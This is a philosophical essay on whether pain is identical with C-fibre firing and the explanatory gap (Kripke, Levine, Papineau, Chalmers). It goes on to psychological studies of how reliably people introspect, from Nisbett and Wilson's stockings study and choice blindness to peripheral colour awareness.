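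In *Landscape of Consciousness* in December 2025, McGinn proposed that all consciousness is perception of one's own brain, and that pain is the perception of C-fibres firing. The sufferer does not perceive the firing *as* firing, just as someone can look at a collection of atoms without seeing it as atoms. By "perceive" he means little more than that the mind responds reliably to what the brain is doing. A sufferer who perceives their C-fibres in this loose sense learns nothing about how the firing leads to pain, so the theory brings nobody closer to P. McGinn also says that the pain and the firing are as distinct as seeing a dog and the dog, whereas many materialists say that they are identical.

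## Pain and C-fibre firing: whether two routes to one thing create the mystery

Philosophers usually write "pain is the firing of C-fibres" as their example of an experience that is identical with something physical. This is poor physiology. C-fibres are thin, slow nerve fibres that run from the skin, inner organs and teeth towards the spinal cord or brainstem, so they are not part of the brain. Some carry warmth or itch, faster fibres carry the first sharp pain of an injury, and an amputee can feel pain in a missing foot, which sends no signals. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau instead writes "nociceptive-specific neuronal activity", which is activity in nerve cells that respond only to harmful stimuli. Most other philosophers have kept C-fibres as a stand-in for whatever activity physiologists settle on, because the argument is the same either way.

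If an identity of this kind is true, the sufferer and the dentist know one thing by two routes, and there is no gap for McGinn's hidden property to bridge. Russell would have agreed, but he thought physics leaves out what the ache is like in itself. Most physicalists who defend the C-fibre identity think the ache is just the kind of state neuroscientists describe.

Their difficulty is that the identity seems false, even to many people who accept it.

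### Why it looks unlike "water is H2O"

Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, gave the best-known argument against identifying pain with C-fibre firing in lectures at Princeton in 1970. He held that if heat is the motion of molecules, it could not have been anything else, and he offered an explanation of why it seems that it could. On his explanation, we imagine people who feel cold near fast-moving molecules, or who get our sensation of heat from something else, and we wrongly describe these as cases of heat or molecular motion without the other. We have only imagined heat causing a different sensation, or something else causing the same one.

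It also seems that there could be pain without C-fibre firing. To explain this impression in the same way, we would have to say that we imagined something that merely *feels* like pain. But anything that feels like pain is pain. As Levine says in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, the ordinary distinction between how a thing appears and how it really is does not apply to conscious states. So Kripke could not explain the impression away, and he concluded that the identity is very probably false. He imagined God making the world, and thought that God had only to set molecules moving to make heat, but seemingly had to do more than make C-fibres fire to make pain.

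A physicalist can accept Kripke's premise that whatever feels like pain is pain and still say that pain has a physical nature the sufferer doesn't notice. The premise is much weaker than the thesis of revelation, on which a person in pain learns everything there is to know about pain. But the physicalist still needs some other explanation of why the identity between pain and C-fibre firing looks as if it could be false.

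The American philosopher Joseph Levine did not think that Kripke had refuted materialism, but he thought the argument pointed to a real difficulty. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) compares "pain is the firing of C-fibers" with "heat is the motion of molecules". Once we know about the molecules, we understand why heat does things like make gases expand. Similarly, C-fibre firing might explain why a person with a burnt hand winces and keeps away from the stove. But in a passage that Polger and Sufka quote, Levine says this explanation leaves out "why pain should feel the way it does". Nothing about the firing seems to fit the feeling of pain better than the feeling of a tickle. Levine called this the explanatory gap.

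*What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?* (Papineau, 2011) compares pain with water. Even if we had excellent evidence that pain is C-fibre firing, we would still want to know why there is pain when C-fibres fire. By contrast, nobody who has learned some chemistry goes on to ask why there is water when there is H2O.

Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, finds the same contrast in what people can sensibly deny. It makes no sense to say that water and H2O are two things that always occur together, but it does make sense to say this of pain and brain activity, as some dualists do.

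Physicalists could avoid identifying pain with C-fibre firing. Many are functionalists, who say that an octopus without our nerves could be in pain as long as it was in a state with the right causes and effects. But this doesn't answer Levine's question, because it seems just as easy to imagine a creature that is in such a state and feels nothing, or feels something else.

### One state and two ways of thinking about it

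One argument against identifying pain with C-fibre firing is that I know my ache by introspection but know nothing about C-fibres that way, so the two must be different. Paul Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, answers with a counterexample. John knows that aspirin relieves pain but doesn't know that acetylsalicylic acid does, because he doesn't know that they are the same substance. Knowing something about a thing under one name but not another therefore doesn't show that the names refer to different things.

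So the difference between the two routes does not show that the identity is false. Several philosophers have even argued that this difference explains why the identity *looks* false. If they are right, we don't need McGinn's hidden property to explain our bafflement.

Thomas Nagel offered an early version of this idea in footnote 11 of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, where he distinguishes two ways of imagining. To imagine something perceptually, we put ourselves in a state like the one we would be in if we perceived it. To imagine something sympathetically, we put ourselves in a state like the thing itself, which works only for states of mind. For example, I imagine a nerve by picturing it, and an ache by calling up a feeling faintly like one.

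When you imagine a toothache without C-fibre firing, you summon up the ache sympathetically and picture an inactive nerve. These two acts of imagination are independent and cannot conflict, so you will succeed whether or not such a toothache is possible. Nagel concluded that the relation between an experience and its brain state will look accidental even if it is necessary. This gives physicalists the explanation Kripke thought they couldn't have, and it does not require anything to feel like pain without being pain.

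Christopher Hill developed the idea, first alone and later with Brian McLaughlin. According to Hill, we apply concepts of experiences and concepts of brain states through different faculties and reason with them in different ways, so we should expect to find no connection between them even if they pick out the same property. Doggett, in *Does Nagel's Footnote Eleven Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, calls this the Footnote Eleven View.

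The view undermines the evidence of imagination, but a dualist need not rely on mental pictures. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, counts something as conceivable, at a minimum, if we can't rule it out by reasoning alone, and reasoning alone doesn't seem to rule out C-fibres firing in someone who feels nothing. To explain why, physicalists have had to appeal to our concepts as well as our imagination.

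Most later writers start from Brian Loar's 1990 proposal. Suppose a hiker keeps coming across a certain kind of cactus and learns to recognise it as "one of those", without knowing any botany. A botanist has a theoretical concept of the same species. Neither could discover by reflection that they are thinking of the same plant. Loar held that our concept of pain is like the hiker's concept of the cactus, except that the hiker recognises the cactus by its look, which is a further fact about it, whereas we recognise pain by the pain itself. This helps the physicalist, because if we picked out pain by some further feature, such as its "look" to the mind, a dualist could ask whether that feature was physical.

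Papineau explains why we tend to feel that a description of the brain leaves out the pain. To think about a pain by attending to it or imagining it, a person must have the pain or something like a faint copy of it, whereas thinking about C-fibres doesn't hurt at all. Because the thought about C-fibres leaves out the pain, in the sense that the thinker feels none, it is easy to conclude that the thought is not about the pain. Papineau calls this mistake the antipathetic fallacy. He points out that almost all our thoughts leave out what they are about in this harmless sense. For example, we can think about measles without having it.

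Papineau also thinks that Kripke misdescribed the intuition. Somebody who believes that Cicero and Tully were two Romans thinks the identity is false, not that it is true but might not have been. On Papineau's account, most of us react to "pain is C-fibre firing" in the same way, so there is no appearance of accident to explain, only a persistent appearance of falsehood. By 2011 he held that the impression of an explanatory gap is just this conviction that dualism is true. People ask why C-fibre firing "gives rise to" pain because they already think of them as two things. Papineau says that he still feels the intuition, although he is sure that it is wrong.

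This diagnosis is attractive, but it may not cover enough cases. I can think about last year's toothache without feeling a twinge, and it still seems odd that the toothache was some nerve cells firing. Papineau accepts that we can think about our experiences without reviving them. He says that the intuition should then disappear, and believes that it does. Not all readers who try this will agree. The appeal to two unconnected concepts is safer, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone feels a twinge.

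### McGinn's reply about touch and sight

In his 1989 paper, McGinn thought the two-routes explanation deserved to be taken seriously. His imagined objector says that the link between mind and brain baffles us because no single faculty will ever show us both, so we might have the true explanation and still feel that something was missing.

McGinn asks why facts should seem intelligible only if a single faculty can take them in. He argues that we would not expect a mystery if we had to use touch for one end of a causal link and sight for the other. He then supposes that God reveals property P to us, and asks whether we would still be puzzled merely because we use introspection for pain and perception for brains. He thinks not, and concludes that what we lack is the concept of P.

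He is right that having two faculties is not enough to create a mystery. A cook who sees a flame and feels the pan grow hot is not puzzled by the connection. But touch and sight overlap. I can both see and feel that a coin is round, about an inch across and on the table. Introspection and perception share hardly anything except time, so a dentist and a patient could compare when the trouble started, but little else.

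McGinn could choose a pair of qualities with less overlap, such as a poker's red glow and its heat. These are no more alike than an ache and a neuron, and physics connects them without mystery. It does so by describing the light and the moving molecules, and leaving how the glow looks and how the heat feels to psychology. We can't set aside how the ache feels in the same way, because that is what we were trying to explain. So the comparison doesn't show that people would easily accept a true identity between an ache and a brain state.

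McGinn's remark about God's gift has a further weakness. If the two-routes explanation is correct, people will feel baffled by any account of how pain is related to the brain, including the right one. McGinn therefore could not use bafflement to test whether we had found P.

### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers calls the appeal to special concepts perhaps the most attractive option for a physicalist, but argues that no version of it can work.

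He uses two thought experiments. A philosophical zombie is a being physically identical to a conscious person but with no experience. Mary, whom Frank Jackson invented in 1982, is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she comes out and sees a tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. The physicalists Chalmers has in mind agree that we can conceive of zombies and that Mary learns something, but they hold that zombies are impossible and that Mary only gains a new concept of a brain state she already knew about.

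Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of beings physically just like us who lack these special concepts.

1. Suppose we can. Then the physical facts don't explain why we have the concepts, just as they don't explain why we have experiences. The gap has moved from pain to our way of thinking about pain.
2. Suppose we can't. Then zombies have the concepts too. But zombies are not in our position. When zombie Mary leaves her room, she can start sorting red things from green ones, and she can think "I am in this state now", but she has no experience for her to discover the character of. So the concepts don't explain what the real Mary learns.

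Either way, he says, the strategy fails. He supports the second part by imagining that we build a machine whose thoughts about one of its internal states contain that very state, as Papineau says ours do. If we replaced that state with a different one that did the same job, nobody would expect the machine's knowledge to change. The machine could think "this state", but it would know nothing about what the state was like in itself.

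Chalmers classes Loar's theory as "thick", because it assumes that experiences present themselves to us directly and offers no physical account of how. He classes Papineau's as "thin", because a zombie could satisfy it.

Papineau accepts both halves of the dilemma and denies that either is a problem. We can think about our concepts of pain in two ways, just as we can about pain. If we think of them by way of the experiences they contain, we can conceive of physical duplicates without them, and he explains this new gap as he explained the first one. Chalmers objects that this explanation is either circular or endless. Papineau says he is happy to continue for as long as Chalmers is. If we think of the concepts in physical terms, zombies have them, and a zombie philosopher would complain that talk about neurons leaves something out. Papineau accepts this because he thinks a physical duplicate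 of a conscious person must be conscious, so an account that fits "zombies" also fits us.

Balog, also a physicalist, agrees with Chalmers that only a description in terms of experience can explain what Mary learns, and that physics cannot explain the truth of that description in the transparent way chemistry explains water. But if physicalism is true, the same fact also has a physical description, and physics does explain it under *that* description. The gap is then a feature of the descriptions. Anyone who insists that it must show a gap in the world is assuming the principle that physicalists dispute.

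She admits that physicalists also assume something their opponents dispute, that a purely physical world with experiences in it is conceivable. She calls the result a stalemate and thinks it is enough for physicalists, who only needed to show that their view is still possible.

That seems a fair verdict, and Chalmers is closer to it than he might sound. He claims only that special concepts give no support to the identity of pain with a physical state, not that his dilemma refutes it. Physicalists have made it plausible that pain and C-fibre firing would seem different even if they were one thing. They would also seem different if they were two, so the appearance is almost no evidence either way. This weakens the case of Kripke and of anyone who finds the identity absurd, but it does nothing to prove the identity.

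The claim that pain is C-fibre firing needs support from elsewhere. Balog thinks further experiments will not settle it, since the claim and its denial predict the same correlations, and that we must compare how simple the two views are and how much they explain. One argument she cites is about causes. A pain makes a man pull his hand off the stove, and physicists generally assume that the movement of his arm has a sufficient physical cause. If the pain is not physical, then either it does nothing, or the movement has two sufficient causes, or the physicists are wrong. None of these is appealing. This is probably the best reason anyone has for believing the identity, and it depends on reasoning about what we learn from both introspection and the study of brains.

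Even so, we might accept the identity and still not understand it. Balog raises the possibility that we cannot understand consciousness. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, Levine's later work has moved from physicalism towards strong emergentism, the view that experience arises from physical things but that no facts about them explain it.

### Churchland's trained introspectors

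Churchland thinks that identities in science rest on how well a new theory reproduces an old one. We accept that temperature is the average energy of molecules because a theory of moving molecules yields laws that closely match the older laws of heat. He thinks it unreasonable to demand that neuroscientists also deduce the feeling of pain, since nobody can deduce from the theory of H2O molecules that water is blue, only that it scatters light of certain wavelengths. Levine could reply that the blueness left unexplained is how the light looks to us, so the example includes the kind of conscious experience whose explanation is in dispute.

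Churchland's more original proposal is that introspection is a skill, which we currently exercise with the modest vocabulary of everyday psychology. He compares it to trained perception. A child hears a symphony as one seamless sound, but forty years later, as its conductor, hears separate chords and instruments. An expert wine taster can pick out tannin and glycol where other people just taste red wine. Similarly, if we trained people in the concepts of a completed neuroscience, they might come to notice dopamine levels or the firing rates of particular pathways as readily as a musician notices a minor seventh. He thinks this would feel exactly the same as ordinary introspection, because we have been introspecting brain states all along.

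On this basis Churchland denies that Mary must be ignorant in her room. Some musicians can imagine how a chord they have never heard will sound, and then recognise it when someone plays it. Mary might likewise imagine a cortical state she has never been in. Churchland's test is to put her into that state and see whether she can identify it, by introspection alone, as "a spiking frequency of 90 hertz". The musicians have an advantage, though, because they have heard the individual notes and only have to combine them, and it is not obvious what Mary could combine to imagine red.

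Anyone who stubs a toe can already get a small part of this training. They feel a sharp pain at once and a duller, more diffuse one about a second later. The second pain is delayed mainly because its signal travels along the slow C-fibres. Someone who has read this can learn to think "here come the C-fibres" without conscious inference, and they will usually be right.

It is less clear what such reports would prove. Shoemaker, in *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection*, grants that people might learn to make them "in a quasi-introspective way". But a dualist can say that the same training would work if pains always accompanied C-fibre firing without being identical to it, just as someone with a bad knee may learn to predict rain from the ache. Churchland's trained observers would be introspecting their brains only if the identity were already true. Mandik (2006) sets out a different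 objection, based on the view that introspection reveals only what an experience represents. On this view, someone looking at a blue square would find blueness and squareness, and anything they said about their cortex would come from what they had learned.

The proposal is more useful as a test of why people find the identity hard to believe. Thinking about C-fibres doesn't now bring an ache to mind, but after enough practice it might, because the trained person would apply the same concept to a trace on a screen and to the ache. If Papineau is right, the feeling that the neural description leaves the pain out should then weaken. McGinn would expect the trained person to be as puzzled as ever, since they would still have no concept of P. If the puzzlement faded, that would support Papineau's diagnosis but would not show that pain is C-fibre firing, since people also stop noticing a problem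 when they get used to it.

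## Stockings and photographs: people who misreport why they chose

Churchland thought that people could learn to introspect far better than they do now. Psychologists have mostly studied how well people introspect without training, often by asking them why they chose something. Much of this work goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no introspective access to the processes behind their judgements and choices, and that their explanations are usually guesses that feel like observations.

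### Four identical pairs of stockings

Their best-known evidence came about by accident. Posing as consumer researchers in shops, they tried to alter the smell of some clothes to see whether it affected people's opinions. That failed, but they noticed that the position of the clothes made a difference. In one study, 378 passers-by compared four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The interviewer asked each person which article was the best quality and then why they had chosen it.

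People tended to choose whatever was furthest to the right. With the stockings, they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it might have had an effect, virtually everybody said no, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they were "dealing with a madman".

Nisbett and Wilson don't report how often people gave each reason, but they mention knit, sheerness and weave as plausible reasons for liking stockings. None of these could have distinguished one pair from another. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that shoppers passed over the pairs they saw first because they habitually look around before choosing.

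They also admitted weaknesses in the study. Some shoppers may have realised that position mattered and denied it to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been only one cause among several. A woman who praised the weave could have been right about why she thought the stockings were good, even if position decided which of four equally good pairs she picked.

The study shows that people overlooked a cause, but it does not show where their explanations came from. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people ask themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice, then report the answer as if they had observed it in themselves. In their example, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and checked only that the people he most disliked were not there.

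Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea. Women read a long file about someone applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or was someone the reader expected to meet. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. The experimenters compared the ratings from different versions of the file to work out how much influence the details really had. They also asked other people, who never saw a file, to guess how such details would influence them.

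The readers' reports closely matched the outsiders' guesses, with correlations ranging from 0.77 to 0.99 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none). For ratings of intelligence, both groups were very accurate, and their answers correlated with the real effects at 0.94 for the readers and 0.98 for the outsiders. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, the readers' correlations with the real effects were only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about equally badly.

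Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people. Such a belief can be right in a particular case, so an accurate report is not enough to show that someone has introspected. They proposed counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than one an outsider could give from a general description of the situation.

### The swapped photographs

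Nobody can tell which shoppers chose their stockings because of position, since the effect shows up only in the group. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, found a way to identify individuals who gave reasons that could not be true.

They showed pairs of photographs of women's faces to 120 people, 70 of them women, and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The participant pointed to one, and the experimenter put both photographs face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, explained the choice. Each person saw fifteen pairs. On three of them the experimenter used a card trick, with a second card hidden behind each photograph, to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

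Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked to choose. Some saw pairs that other people had rated as fairly similar, while others saw pairs that looked quite different.

Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly, and the researchers excluded them. The rest went through 354 swaps and noticed 46 of them, or 13 per cent, at the time. The researchers then interviewed them with increasingly pointed questions and let them pick out photographs that might have been switched. Even with these later reports included, participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. They did somewhat better with unlimited time, but no better when the two faces looked very different. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a trick if somebody had tried it on them.

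Independent raters who did not know which faces had been swapped found the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped faces equally detailed, emotional and confident. Some people justified their choice by a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of somebody solemn. So people sometimes kept a trace of their real reason without noticing that it no longer matched the photograph.

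Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that people may make up their reasons on ordinary trials too. The similarity between the two sets of reports is weak evidence for this, because invented reasons could resemble real ones even if most of the reasons people give are real. But the similarity does mean that we can't tell real reasons from invented ones by how detailed or confident they sound.

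Alternatively, people may come to prefer the face they are holding and sincerely say what they like about it. This is quite plausible for photographs of strangers, where most preferences are probably slight. But the participants would still be wrong about why they originally chose, because a feature of the rejected face cannot have attracted them to the other one.

The Swedish group calls the effect choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) offer it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought was constantly cited but not followed up in experiments. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In an experiment from *Choice Blindness* (2006), a doctoral thesis from Lund University, supermarket shoppers sampled two jams or two teas and chose one. After the researchers secretly switched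 the contents, the shoppers sampled their supposed choice again and explained why they preferred it. They detected no more than a third of the switches.

### What people can report accurately

Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that psychologists were wrong to distrust everything people say about their own thinking. According to their theory, whatever a person is attending to is held briefly in short-term memory, and people can report it accurately if they speak during a task or immediately afterwards. Later they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, which is less reliable. If they never attended to something, they can't remember it, and they have to infer an answer if an experimenter presses them for one.

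They had good evidence for the favourable half of this theory. In one card-sorting experiment, people said which rule they were following and then placed a card. The placement matched the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon also reinterpreted a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson had used. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most people soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he asked how they had thought of the solution. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching it in more than one step did mention the hint. Those who left it out said the whole idea came to them at once, so they may have had no intermediate thought to remember.

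This explains the silence well, but not the false reports. Maier first gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said this hint had helped and denied that the swinging cord had helped. People who correctly mentioned the swinging cord may likewise have been inferring that it helped.

Ericsson and Simon complain that many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson cite left too long between the event and the question. The stockings study had no such delay, since the interviewer asked for reasons as soon as a shopper announced a choice. But Ericsson and Simon's point about attention applies here. The shoppers presumably never thought of position as a reason, and nobody could remember what they would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order. The shoppers had to infer an answer, so their mistakes don't show that people are unreliable about what they did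 attend to.

The two sides are closer than they appear. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, and often know the intermediate results of their thinking, such as an image that comes to mind on the way to a solution. The two sides now disagree mainly about how much of an ordinary decision people attend to while making it.

### Asking how instead of why

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment with 30 management and engineering students. Each student had three swapped photographs. For two of these photographs, the interviewer asked the usual question about why the student had chosen that face. For the remaining one, the photograph stayed face down while the interviewer questioned the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

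The interviewer asked the student to recall the moment when the two faces appeared, and to say what they had looked at first and what happened next. The interviewer asked how the student had chosen, never why, and tried not to suggest anything about the faces. The student turned the photograph over only after these questions.

Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80 per cent) after the long interview and 16 of 48 (33 per cent) without it. (The description of the method gives 24 and 46 trials, which makes little difference.) But they noticed only 8 of the 25 when they turned the photograph over. They reported the other 12 in questioning at the end of the session, in some cases only after the interviewer had explained the trick. Without the long interview, students noticed 5 of 48 swaps immediately, so immediate detection was still much higher with it.

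The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped and could have conveyed this without meaning to. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the recordings contain no hints about the faces, and that using a second person would have changed the trick. Even so, a repeat in which the interviewer didn't know this would be much more convincing.

They also go too far in concluding that if students remember the moment of choice well enough to detect a swap, we can trust their descriptions of how they chose. Somebody can remember *which* face they preferred and be wrong about what made them prefer it. A shopper might recall exactly which stockings she picked and the order in which she handled them without suspecting that the order influenced her. The experiment does show that people remember more than they seem to when an experimenter hands them a photograph and asks why they chose it. That question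 encourages them to look at the photograph and justify the choice.

### Comparing people's reports with their choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, set out to measure what influenced each person's choices and compare it with what that person said had influenced them. In one version, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic.

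Suppose a person gives each attribute a weight, *w*, according to how much it matters to them, and each home has a value, *x*, on each attribute. The person could then score a home like this and choose the one with the higher score:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Someone who keeps choosing larger homes with worse kitchens must be giving more weight to size. With 100 choices, a computer can search for the weights that best fit those choices. People also take shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute, so the researchers fitted models that included three common shortcuts and their combinations. Only 40 per cent of participants seemed to use the full formula. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they may have underestimated how well people know their own choices.

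After making their choices, participants rated how much weight they had given each attribute. For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine recovered from the choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding people who relied on one attribute, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When the researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of the task, they predicted an average correlation of 0.44.

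The researchers then applied a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed each participant's choices to an outside observer and paid the observer to work out the weights as accurately as possible. The observers' average correlations were lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers had seen the choices, so they had more evidence than Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that introspection gave the choosers their advantage.

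Participants were worse at saying which shortcuts they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the right combination, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance.

The conditions favoured accurate reports. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and later asked about the same attributes that had described the homes. The shoppers had neither advantage. Some participants may also have known their tastes beforehand. A man who has always hated traffic could have said, before seeing any of the homes, how much it would matter to him, and observers don't know this about him. Observers who resembled the participants demographically did no better than others, but participants could still have drawn on more personal knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested asking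 people both before and after they choose how much weight they give each attribute, which would show how much they learn from choosing.

The accuracy of people's reports also seems to depend on what they are choosing. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* found that the weights behind parents' choices of school matched the weights they reported only weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.4. In one of its studies, about one choice in six would have been different if the parents had followed the weights they thought they were using.

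### Causes and experiences

All of this evidence is about the causes of choices. Someone who says "I chose these stockings because of the weave" implies that they might have chosen another pair if the weave had been worse. Attending to a present state of mind can't show what would have happened in other circumstances. So introspection may never have been able to settle why people choose what they do, however well it works on experiences. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related argument, that people who use the stocking study to discredit introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to be about.

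Nisbett and Wilson make the same distinction. They say that people know what their current sensations are, and they contrast mental processes with "private facts that can be known with near certainty". They think people overrate their knowledge of causes partly because they do know so much else about themselves.

The shopper is like someone with a toothache who blames the wrong tooth but is right about the ache. A participant who praises the dark hair in a swapped photograph is right about the face in front of them but wrong about which face they chose a few seconds ago. Neither experiment undermines Russell's claim that we know what an ache is like. McGinn might even welcome the results, because if introspection doesn't show shoppers that the position of some stockings influenced them, it is no surprise that it doesn't show how a brain produces an ache.

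One experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss comes closer to a mistake about pain. Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to repeat it. They gave some a good reason to do so and told others, in effect, that the experimenter was merely curious. The second group learned better and showed weaker skin responses to the shocks. The usual explanation is that they justified agreeing to repeat the task by deciding that the shocks were not so painful. Yet they did not report significantly less pain than the others.

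If their pain had lessened, they failed to notice. But skin responses and learning scores are indirect signs of pain, and these people may have felt as much as they said. Psychologists need a better check to show that somebody is wrong about a present experience, and their most promising cases concern what people think they see at the edge of the visual field.

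## The edge of the visual field: errors about present experience

Suppose you draw a playing card without looking at it, keep your eyes fixed on something straight ahead, and slowly move the card at arm's length from just outside your field of view towards the centre. You will probably notice quite early that something is moving. The colour takes longer to make out, and the card has to be almost in front of you before you can tell a jack from a queen.

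Dennett suggested this test in 1991. Human eyes pick up fine detail only within one or two degrees of the point they are looking at, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Most people don't expect this, and Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, reports that they laugh or are dismayed when they try the test. When he asks people how much of their desk looks clear to them at any one moment, most accept that an area of about a square foot does. He thinks they are wrong about the experience they are having while he asks. If so, this is a more serious mistake than misreporting why they chose a pair of stockings.

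The card test can't prove that people misjudge their experience, because it tests what they can identify. Schwitzgebel agrees that somebody can misjudge their eyesight without misjudging their experience. Perhaps the brain normally uses memory and general knowledge to sharpen what we experience away from the centre. If so, it couldn't do this in the test, where people hold their eyes still and don't know which card they have drawn.

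### Draining the colour from a scene

In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) gave 160 people virtual-reality headsets that tracked their gaze and showed them 20-second, 360-degree films of scenes such as a symphony rehearsal or people dancing in the street. Participants could move their eyes and heads freely, and their only task was to explore, though they knew that questions would follow.

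The first four films were in full colour, as were the first seven seconds of the fifth. Over the next five seconds the computer gradually removed the colour from everything except a circle around the point where the person was looking. For the last eight seconds the circle followed the person's gaze, and everything outside it was grey. Inside the circle, only the area within four degrees of the centre kept its full colour, and the rest faded to grey towards the rim. Each person saw a circle of one of four sizes.

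The experimenters then asked four questions, starting with whether anything had seemed strange and ending with whether the colours had seemed different. Finally they put the person back in the same scene, switched the grey on and off, and asked whether the person had noticed it before. They counted people as unaware only if those people said no every time.

The smallest circle had a radius of 10 degrees, which is less than 5 per cent of the visual field, and 30 per cent of the people shown it noticed nothing. The figure rose to 50 per cent with a radius of 17.5 degrees, 65 per cent with 25 degrees and 83 per cent with 32.5 degrees. Once they knew what to look for, all the participants could see the grey clearly and were astonished that they had missed it.

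The limits of their eyes do not explain why they missed the loss of colour, because the retina has plenty of colour-sensitive cells outside its centre, and people see the colour of large patches there nearly as well as in the centre. Cohen and colleagues suggest that attention usually stays close to where the eyes are pointing. In a second experiment, 20 people who already knew the colour would disappear watched for the change and pressed a button when they saw it. They still could not reliably detect it when it began more than about 37.5 degrees from the centre, and a circle of that radius covers less than a third of what we ordinarily see.

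Part of the effect may have little to do with the edge of vision, because the colour faded slowly and people often miss gradual changes in plain view. It is also unclear what the unaware participants were experiencing. Their experience of the periphery may have turned grey without their noticing. It may have stayed colourful because their brains went on supplying the colours from the first seven seconds, in which case they were wrong about the film but right about their own experience. Or they may have noticed the grey and forgotten it within seconds. Cohen and colleagues think it would be odd to forget anything so striking, but accept that it may be impossible to rule this out by questioning people afterwards.

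They also leave open whether the brain fills in missing colours. It is extremely hard to tell someone who experiences green at the edge of vision from someone who merely knows that the tree there is green. At a conference in May, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) presented evidence that memory of a scene makes people more aware of the colour around its edges (*Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*). The memory may change their experience, or it may change only what they are ready to report.

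If the participants' experience did turn grey, that counts against Russell's claim that no evidence suggests we lack the percepts we think we have, since they would presumably have said they were seeing colour all around if asked. But nobody asked them to describe their experience during the film, and the questions afterwards were mainly about the film. Schwitzgebel needs a different kind of evidence to show that people make mistakes when they try to introspect.

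### Wrong the first time or wrong the second

He asks people to take a book, let their eyes wander over the cover, and think about how the parts they are *not* looking at appear to them. This takes some practice, because we normally look at whatever we are thinking about. Most of the people he has spoken to conclude, to their surprise, that things become unclear only a few degrees from the centre, and that a tiny clear patch moves rapidly around a rather vague background.

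Schwitzgebel has a plausible explanation of why they thought otherwise. They asked whether the stapler on the desk was clear, looked at it, and found that it was. They did the same with the pen and the grain of the wood, then concluded that everything was clear at once. Someone might similarly think a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they check.

His argument works even if he has misdescribed vision. If the whole desk really does look sharp, then people were right at first and went wrong later, after reflecting patiently in good conditions. Either way, they made a large mistake about an experience while they were having it.

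One could object that people's experiences differ, so that everybody is right about their own. Schwitzgebel doubts that they differ so much. Feet vary, but they all have bones and skin, and he expects experience to vary within similar limits. If one person had a clear field 100 degrees wide and another had one of two degrees, eyesight tests ought to reveal the difference. Introspection might also change the experience, so that the field is broad when people first reflect on it and narrow when they try again. Each report would then be true when they made it, but they would be wrong to think they had corrected a mistake, and they would learn little from introspection about their experience the rest of the time.

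His evidence is informal. He gives no numbers for how many people changed their minds, and he says he hopes he hasn't browbeaten them. This matters less than it would in most arguments, because if he did talk people into false descriptions of their present experience, they would still be unreliable introspectors.

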